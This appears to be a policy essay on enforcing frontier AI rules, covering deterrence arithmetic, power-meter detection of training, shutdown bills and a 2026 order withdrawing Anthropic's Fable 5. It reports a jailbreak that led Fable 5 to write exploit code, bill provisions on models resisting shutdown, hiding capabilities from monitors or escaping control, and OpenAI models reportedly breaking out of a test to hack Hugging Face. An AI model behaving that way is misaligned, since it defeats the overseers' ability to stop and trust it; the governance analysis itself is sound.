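# Making frontier AI rules self-enforcing when developers control the compute and the models

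## What a self-enforcing rule is, and what AI developers control

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments have begun to write rules for them. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Federal measures remain largely voluntary, and the bills in Congress that would require ways to suspend or shut down a dangerous system have not become law, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States* (2026).

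An order to a frontier developer has a weakness, which is that the developer itself usually has to carry it out. The developer owns or rents the chips, keeps the only full copies of the model, writes the software and has most of the information about what the model can do.

A California proposal shows the difficulty of enforcing a rule that depends on the developer's cooperation. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, including one to let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and the order would bind the developer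 immediately, even during a court challenge. California has no such power today, so the legislature would first have to pass a law, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) points out. The panel also wants developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. That is sensible, but the developer's own engineers would carry out the shutdown, so the state would be relying on a company that had already refused to act.

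In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern. Different parties hold the ability to build a frontier model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and no structure connects them. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. As a first step, they propose that each laboratory publicly name the person who can halt a system and report whether anyone has ever tested the halt. A regulator would then know whom to contact, but this would not help much if that person refused to halt the system.

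### Two routes to compliance

A rule is self-enforcing if the regulated firm follows it because breaking it would leave the firm worse off (the incentive route), or because the firm cannot break it without help from others (the means route). The means route works by taking away something the firm would need to break the rule.

Edward Cheng's *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006) draws a similar distinction for ordinary law. Cheng uses "fiat" for a prohibition backed by punishment and "structure" for an arrangement that makes the unwanted conduct less profitable or more troublesome. Suppose the post office collected outgoing mail in open wicker baskets and nosy neighbours kept stealing it. A legislature could raise the penalty for stealing mail and have police watch a few baskets, or it could require steel boxes. A thief would need a lockpick or a cutting torch to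 open a steel box, and carrying one makes the thief easier to catch. Cheng calls this effect Type I structure, and it still depends on police and courts. The box also stops nearly everyone from trying, an effect he calls Type II and describes as "essentially self-executing".

Cheng concedes that the two types are ends of a continuum, but the distinction is still useful for AI rules. An electricity meter that reveals secret training is Type I and belongs to the incentive route, because the developer can still train but expects someone to notice. A chip that stops working without a current licence is Type II and belongs to the means route.

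His best example of success is income tax. American employers withhold tax from wages before they pay their workers, and banks report interest to the tax authority. Internal Revenue Service studies consistently find far higher compliance for wages, interest and dividends than for income without withholding or reporting. Withholding works because the employer holds the money first and gains little from the worker's evasion.

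Cheng argues that a chief advantage of structure is that the law can regulate a few large institutions with known addresses instead of millions of individuals. Frontier developers are already such institutions. But they also resemble the thief with the cutting torch, because they have money, skilled engineers and a better understanding of the equipment than any agency has. Cheng accepts that determined offenders will find a way around most structures. Somebody else therefore has to fill the employer's role, most plausibly a chip maker or a cloud company, and that only helps if the supplier has less to gain from the breach than the developer does.

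Structural rules have other limits that also apply to AI. There may be no suitable intermediary, or the available mechanism may be too intrusive to adopt. Cheng proposes keeping ordinary penalties for the few who get past the barrier, so that the two approaches support each other.

Some regulatory designs rely on incentives alone. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives a mathematical version in which the regulator charges an entry fee and offers a set of licences, designed so that a non-compliant provider cannot expect to earn the fee back from any of them. Such a provider chooses to stay out of the market. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees assume rational providers and do not physically restrict deployment. A company that misjudges its own interest, or that values being first above any sum of money, can still deploy its model.

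### The compliance condition

The incentive route rests on a comparison in the tradition of the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 article on crime and punishment Cheng cites for the basic idea of deterrence. A firm that weighs costs and benefits will follow a rule when

pS + L ≥ G

G is the gain from breaking the rule, such as revenue from a model that ought to be offline or a few months' lead over a rival. S is the sanction, such as a fine, a lost licence or a forfeited deposit, expressed in money. The chance that the firm suffers the sanction is p. This is lower than the chance of detection, because after someone notices the breach, a regulator still has to prove it and decide to act. L covers the losses a violator suffers without any prosecution, such as customers who leave, staff who resign, or the expense of hiding the breach.

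Many of those losses begin only when the breach is discovered, so L has to be an expected value too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar test for organisations that hold personal data, but multiplies both the penalty and its own term L by the probability of detection. Keeping L separate from that probability lets it include losses a violator bears even if nobody ever finds out. The clearest example is the resources spent on concealment.

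The same work shows how repeating a modest inspection raises the chance of detection. In its example, an auditor examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and has a 0.8 probability of spotting a deficiency in a control they examine. The chance of catching a given deficiency in one audit is then 0.8 × 8/20, or 0.32. Over three annual audits, it rises to about 0.69. Better tests or better-chosen targets raise the chance of detection without adding auditors.

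In an invented example, a rule requires a developer to let an outside body test each new model before the company's own staff may use it. Skipping the test saves the developer time worth $400 million, so G is 400. The fine is $1,000 million, the chance of having to pay it is 0.2, and the developer expects to lose $50 million in other ways. The left side of the condition is 0.2 × 1,000 + 50 = 250. This is 150 less than G, so the condition fails even though the fine is two and a half times the gain.

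Any one of the three terms can close the gap:

- Raising p from 0.2 to 0.35, through better inspection, gives 350 + 50 = 400.
- Raising S from $1,000 million to $1,750 million gives the same 350 + 50.
- Raising L from $50 million to $200 million gives 200 + 200. Large customers might bring this about by writing into their contracts a right to leave after a breach.

At exactly 400 the developer is indifferent, so a regulator would want some margin. In practice it probably matters whether the chance of detection or the penalty S rises, though it makes no difference in the arithmetic. Cheng reports research in which certainty of detection deterred much more than severity of punishment. A 50% chance of punishment had some effect, and a 10% chance had almost none. The evidence is thin for this purpose, because both figures come from an experiment in a behavioural psychology journal, and a company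 with a legal department may calculate more coolly. S also has a ceiling, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Legislatures often set maximum penalties far below that. New York's new law allows at most $3 million for a repeated violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

G is the hardest term to estimate because only the developer knows what a breach is worth to it, and only roughly. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company which pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. They cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. With commitments of that size, a few months' delay can cost more than any fine in current law. A rule that binds every rival at once reduces the fear of falling behind, but it doesn't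 remove the temptation to break the rule to get ahead.

Even if a regulator gets all of this right, breaches can still succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements between states to restrain AI development, where a cheating state tries to gain a decisive lead before anyone finds out. In one of its worked cases, a 32% chance of detection within the window the cheater needs to gain that lead is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. But a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Under the paper's formula, holding the success rate below a chosen level β requires at least ln(1/β)/w findings a month, where w is the length of the window in months. To bring the success rate down from 68% to 10%, inspectors would need about six times as many findings a month as deterrence requires.

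The model is about states, but the gap it reveals also applies to companies. Deterrence is good enough when breaches are rare, do limited damage and can be punished afterwards. If a single breach could be catastrophic, a good average outcome offers little reassurance, and the case for the means route is much stronger.

### What a developer holds

Training a model means running a vast number of calculations over data and adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step. The finished numbers are the model weights. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both need compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

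Rules are easier to enforce on chips than on model weights. Weights are a file, so copying them leaves the original in place, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Because chips are physical objects, outsiders can detect large installations, count what they contain and deny access to them, none of which is easy with data or algorithms, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The Board adds that only a few companies supply or own the most advanced equipment. It also estimates that compute for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, which makes developers increasingly dependent on these suppliers.

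Most frontier models are hosted, meaning that users send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and never receive the weights. Whoever controls the servers can withdraw a hosted model in minutes. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights and cannot recall the copies, even if ordered to.

A developer can also use a model without releasing it publicly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones. For research, companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. All of this can continue after the company withdraws the public version of the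 model.

### Who can carry out a rule, and who can see a breach

Frontier AI rules mostly ask for one of five things, and the developer's grip is not equally tight on all of them.

| Rule | Who must act | Who else could bring the result about | Could an outsider see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents, tests or capabilities | Developer | Employees and outside evaluators could supply part of the information; a cloud company could report compute use | A missing scheduled report, yes; an omission or a false statement, rarely |
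| Stop serving a model | Developer, and any cloud company that hosts it | Cloud company, by closing access; power supplier, by cutting off the whole site; nobody, once the weights are public | Yes for a public service, since users notice at once; less surely for a few private customers |
| Stop internal use | Developer | Cloud company, if the developer rents the chips; power supplier, at the same crude level | Hardly at all |
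| Stop training | Developer | Cloud company; chip maker, by withholding new chips or building in controls; power supplier | Partly, with meters or inspectors at the site |
| Secure the weights | Developer, and any cloud company that stores them | Chip maker and cloud company, by supplying protective hardware and storage; the power supplier has no useful part | Inspectors can examine the safeguards; a theft may stay hidden even from the developer |

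Power suppliers are less useful for enforcing rules than they may seem. Cutting off a data centre's power stops every job in the building, including those of unrelated customers, and a site with its own generators can keep running for a while. Cloud companies can be far more selective, but only over machines they run, so they can't stop a developer from using its own data centre.

Visibility varies just as widely between public and internal use. Kwon and Casper mention that public models draw user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal use produces none of these, and the use developers want most is internal AI research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that hidden deployment might eventually show through its economic, scientific or military effects, but notes that these signs could come late if the violator uses the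 system only inside one organisation, for example to do AI research.

The law only partly covers internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found apparently no governance of it. California and New York have since passed laws that expressly address it, but Kwon and Casper say that key terms such as "extensively" remain undefined and that neither law provides for independent verification. A federal bill they examined would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but its penalties would apply only once a system is released outside the company. Regulators would also have to know already which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular, because regulators need information to begin oversight but could compel companies to provide it only through oversight.

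Training falls in between because it leaves a physical trace. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate together, which draws a lot of power, and then exchange results, which draws less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a data centre's power draw and tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could distinguish this rhythm from ordinary inference. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

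They then tried eight ways of hiding training from the meter. Only extreme variation in the amount of work done at each step succeeded. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale experiments, hiding training this way also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. The meter therefore raises both p and L in the compliance condition, and the increase in L applies even if nobody catches the operator, because the extra compute is needed either way.

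The meter may work less well in real data centres, since the power traces came from a model rather than a working facility. It detects a regular rhythm, which some loads other than training also produce. An operator might also avoid the monitored site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could split one large training run across several innocuous-looking data centres, and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute worth monitoring.

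### Rules for companies and rules for models

Before any of these rules can apply, the law has to specify what it covers. It can attach duties to models with certain properties (model-based regulation) or to companies, usually because of their size or spending (entity-based regulation).

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, took the first approach. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds become outdated. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that performs better when given more computing time to think about a question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models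 at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

Even counting the operations is contentious, because it is unclear whether the total should include a failed run that engineers restarted from a checkpoint, or the compute that generated artificial training data. Each ambiguity gives the developer room to stay just under the threshold, and means the regulator must audit training records that the developer keeps. A threshold defined by dangerous behaviour would be worse in one respect, since a company could escape regulation by not looking for it.

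Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover, for example, any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. These developers would have continuous duties, whether or not they had released a new model, and the duties could extend to security practices, internal use and the handling of secret algorithms. New York's RAISE Act has a similar trigger. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and makes them register with the state, The Paypers reports. A regulator can establish revenue from a company's accounts, so it can start asking questions without first having to prove how the company trained a model.

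A developer could try to spread its spending across subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and bank regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and so few firms work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that a rule for large firms will miss dangerous capabilities if these spread to smaller ones.

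Federal policy may be moving toward licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) describes a Trump administration framework as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October 2026, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Each approach suits a different enforcement route. Fines, bonds and licences apply to companies, so the incentive route fits an entity-based rule well, and a duty on the whole company leaves it less to gain from relabelling a product. A shutdown order has to identify what must stop. If it names one model, the developer can adjust the weights slightly and claim to be running another. The means route works through equipment, which makes an entity-based rule harder to enforce. A supplier can use a chip or a cloud account to measure how much computation a customer runs, but not the customer's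 annual revenue, so it must find out who the customer is before it can enforce the rule.

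## Orders to shut down a model

In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable AI models three days after launch, and Anthropic obeyed the same evening. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. The case is the best test of a shutdown order so far, but nearly all the conditions favoured the government.

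### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these events. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, took its findings to Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive discussed the issue with US officials on Friday 12 June, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its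 top AI models*.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had 90 minutes to comply, but Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. American users could legally have kept access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

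Anthropic objected publicly the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it had seen the technique expose were minor, already known and discoverable with other companies' models. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop essentially all new releases. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair statutory process based on technical facts.

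The Commerce Department published no reasons for the restrictions. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why they were necessary, and the department declined to comment, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. An unnamed US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could resolve the dispute, and it was resolved in roughly that way.

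Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it reports blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

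*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, sets out three commitments by Anthropic recorded in the letter of 30 June: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic separately announced that it would give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models before release, and supply staff and computing power to help them. Anthropic was now operating under something that looked rather like a licence, although President Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

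### An export law used as an off switch

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive items abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also privately notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to specific parties in China, but had never issued one as broad as the Anthropic directive.

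Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown examines. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order also barred Canadians, which makes the second provision an awkward basis for it.

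Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the more basic question of whether answering a prompt is an export at all. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only an answer, never the weights or the source code. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and Mayer Brown cites three bureau advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that support this reading. Congress is also considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the bureau lacks that authority now.

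Commerce could reply that access leaks the technology, because someone who sends a model enough questions can train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. An engineer can do this laboriously, yet the regulations do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why distillation should be different. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he calls the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He has also raised the possibility, which the Harvard essay discusses, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item. But the directive named the models, not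 any class of answers.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. By then both models had been offline for eleven days. A doubtful legal basis evidently does little to delay an order when the company complies before disputing it.

Anthropic had good reason to obey. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times reports no amounts, but the Export Control Reform Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and up to 20 years in prison for an individual. In the compliance condition, p was close to 1, because anyone with an account could have seen that the models were still running. S included prison time, which a company cannot serve for its executives. L was probably large too, since Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion.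 G was only a few weeks' sales of two new models, and Anthropic could still sell the rest of its range.

### What the June case leaves untested

Most of these terms would change if the government wanted to stop something other than a public service, such as internal use. The directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, but an outsider could not have checked whether they still had access. American employees could have kept using the models for research and to train successor models. A developer that secretly trains a model in the United States, with American staff, and never offers it to foreigners has exported nothing, so export law would give the government no power over it.

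If the weights had been published, the order would have failed completely. The law probably wouldn't have helped either, since the export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, according to the Harvard essay.

It is also unclear how much danger the order removed. Anthropic gave the exploit task from the Amazon report to five of its own older models, two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it reports that all eight produced the same demonstration. The test covered only one vulnerability, and Anthropic had a strong interest in that result. An order against one developer works best when no other model can do what the withdrawn one does, but if the result is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work with another model the next day.

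The order may still have influenced companies that did not receive it. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI described this as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases. Lawyers at Spencer Fane think directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary framework coercive in practice. That seems fair, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful.

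### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some members of Congress want to replace this kind of improvisation with a power written for the purpose. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The procedure has seven steps:

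1. A covered company maintains the technical means to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.
2. When it learns of a "covered incident", it reports to the Secretary within 15 days.
3. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
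4. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
5. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model weights and operating records, notifies users and confirms that it has carried out the order.
6. The Secretary verifies this through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
7. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as refusal, and the order stays in force throughout. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

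Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, and lets the company restart the model if the order was a mistake. It also leaves the company with everything it needs to run the model in private, so the audit in step 6 is very important. The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day.

This would be a clear improvement on the June letter, because the company would know in advance what it had to be able to do, who could order it to act and how to appeal. But the text has several gaps, some of them large.

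The Secretary can act only after one of four kinds of incident. In the first, a model does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The others are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a model hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring system, and loss of control, which includes any case where the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Loss of control requires no actual harm, so the Secretary could act on it before anyone is hurt. The bill is much weaker against misuse. A model that helps someone design a weapon as instructed is pursuing that person's goal, so the Secretary might have to wait until people have died. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would probably not qualify as an incident, in which case the Act would not have authorised the June order.

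The bill does not count an occurrence during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as an incident. This exemption is sensible because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown, but tests can also affect systems outside it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* notes that the bill appeared days after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI said "occurred during an internal evaluation". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a test that has escaped arguably no longer qualifies. However, it does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would surely begin by arguing that such a test falls under that term.

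The bill covers an entity only if it offers its technology to third parties and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. This excludes a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it private, and a well-funded newcomer in its first year of sales. The exemption may be even broader, because the bill defines the covered technology as an AI system whose training compute would cost more than $100 million. If "such technology" means the particular system, every new model is exempt when it launches because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, for example, was released in June 2026 and had no revenue in 2025. A court would probably prefer to count all of a company's qualifying systems together, but the drafters could settle the point by adding a sentence.

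The bill also does little to ensure that the switch works. It requires a company to maintain the capability, but not to demonstrate it to anyone beforehand. California's expert panel asked for a demonstration, which was wiser. The agency's standards for shutting models down would be voluntary. Another clause excuses any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore try in good faith to shut a model down, find that the mechanism had failed, take four weeks to repair it and remain in compliance throughout.

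The listed actions do not include training. The Secretary might still have power over it, since the order may require any proportionate action, but a company could dispute this.

The agency would have 90 days after enactment to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology, and would revisit them every year, so it could fix the coverage problems without new legislation. It could not change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could let the Secretary act sooner.

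### Acting before the harm

The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a second, broader bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Most of it concerns transparency and outside verification, but section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must pose a present or impending, foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

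Congress has not enacted either bill, but Article 93 of the EU AI Act is already in force. It allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
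| Grounds | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Companies covered | Those selling access, with $500 million in revenue from the technology the year before | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Any provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Training and internal use | Training not mentioned; internal use only of systems the bill covers | Both, expressly | Neither; the listed restrictions concern availability on the market |
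| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit stated |
| Check that the company obeyed | Audit after every order | None specific to the order | Requests for documents and evaluations of the model, under neighbouring articles |

The FRONTIER Act would make it hard for a developer to escape an order by relabelling a slightly altered model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover any version the developer makes by modifying the weights and any later model it trains in substantial part on the original's outputs. The order would also bind anyone who knows of it and helps the developer break it. A cloud company that kept hosting a suspended model would therefore risk violating the order, so the government could turn to the company if the developer refused to comply.

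The Secretary could act quickly, but the first order would be provisional, requiring only a preliminary determination and lapsing after at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, and the government would bear the burden of justifying the order. A longer suspension would require a written finding of fact, and a new one for each 90-day renewal. Every order would have to state what would end it. Lutnick's letter of 12 June met none of these requirements. In return, the government would face less delay from litigation. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims, and a lawsuit against a final order would not automatically suspend it. Wilfully defying an order could bring up to 10 years in prison.

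Section 8 is weaker in practice because it neither requires developers to build the means of stopping a model nor sets up an inspection to confirm that they have. This hardly matters for a public service. But the section also covers training and internal use, where a false claim of compliance is hardest to detect and the lack of an inspection is a serious flaw. The Kill Switch Act has an audit but little to apply it to, so the two bills would work better if they were combined.

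The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable. Anthropic could have used such a clause in June but might still have lost, because Secretary Lutnick cited military intelligence rather than catastrophic risk, and another Secretary could do the same.

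Article 93 is gentler in form because the Commission "requests" a measure, but a provider that refuses still faces a fine. Before making the request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue". If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The June dispute ended similarly, with promises in exchange for access, but under Article 93 the Commission would have to issue a formal decision. These powers apply from August 2026. They extend only to the EU market, so the Commission can keep out a model whose weights and servers are in the United States but can't stop the developer from running it at home.

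### The cost of stopping a model that others use

Anthropic's customers received no more warning than Anthropic did. Many had built Fable 5 into software that sends it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, advised them to find every such connection and disable it or redirect it to another model. Some software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company could have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. Before switching models, a business might have to check its promises to customers, its rules on handling data and its validation procedures.

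Contracts gave customers little help. Spencer Fane's lawyers say that suppliers usually give credits for short outages and that a long one may let the customer terminate, but this 18-day outage fell in between. They suggest that customers require suppliers to show they can provide a substitute. Neither firm estimates the losses. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so most customers can't have relied on it much. Stopping a model that had spent a year inside hospital or banking software would cause far greater losses, and officials would know this when deciding whether to stop it.

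The suspension also took a security tool away from defenders. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because allied governments were supposed to be using these models to strengthen their cyber defences just then. The European Commission had only recently gained access to them.

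Measures short of a full shutdown are meant to do less harm. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would let an order apply only to certain users, purposes or channels, or last only while a stated safeguard is missing.

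The June dispute ended with measures of this kind. Organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 first. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. However, Anthropic says the classifier now blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

A partial measure works only if the company has built the means to carry it out. Lutnick's directive applied only to foreigners, but it became a complete shutdown because Anthropic had no way to tell who was foreign. Partial measures are also harder to check from outside. Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was off, but a user can't easily tell whether a developer has halved a model's computing power or disabled a dangerous capability for every customer.

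## Fines and liability

Almost every law and bill on frontier AI relies on money to make developers obey. The fines in American state law are mostly too small to make the largest companies do so. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, its frontier AI law, and a company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every eight minutes. Larger fines would help, but a company can't pay more than it has, and years may pass before it has to pay.

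### How large a fine needs to be

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with its expected cost. To a firm that cares only about averages, a 10% chance of a $10 million fine is as bad as a 50% chance of a $2 million fine. But the second policy costs the state more, because catching half of all offenders takes far more inspectors than catching a tenth of them, while raising the fine costs almost nothing. Becker's model therefore favours high fines and few inspectors.

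If lawmakers want a firm to take account of the damage it does to others, and to go ahead only if the activity is still worthwhile, the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay it. For example, a firm that does $30 million of damage and has a one-in-three chance of having to pay should be fined $90 million. If lawmakers want nobody to commit the offence at all, the fine has to exceed the firm's gain divided by the same chance. This second approach suits defiance of a shutdown order, because no government wants a developer to decide whether the order is worth obeying. Harm is a better measure for accidents, since a useful activity can carry some risk and still be worth having.

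### The judgment-proof problem

Either formula can produce a sum that no company could pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the law professor and economist Steven Shavell explained why a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. Such a firm treats a loss of ten times its assets as no worse than a loss of all its assets, because it goes bankrupt either way.

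Suppose courts could collect at most $100 billion from a developer. Each year there is a 1% chance that one of its models does $500 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. The precaution would save society an average of $4 billion a year (0.8% of $500 billion). It would save the developer only $800 million a year (0.8% of $100 billion), because the developer could not pay for the other $400 billion of damage. The developer would therefore skip the precaution, even though it would save society twice what it costs.

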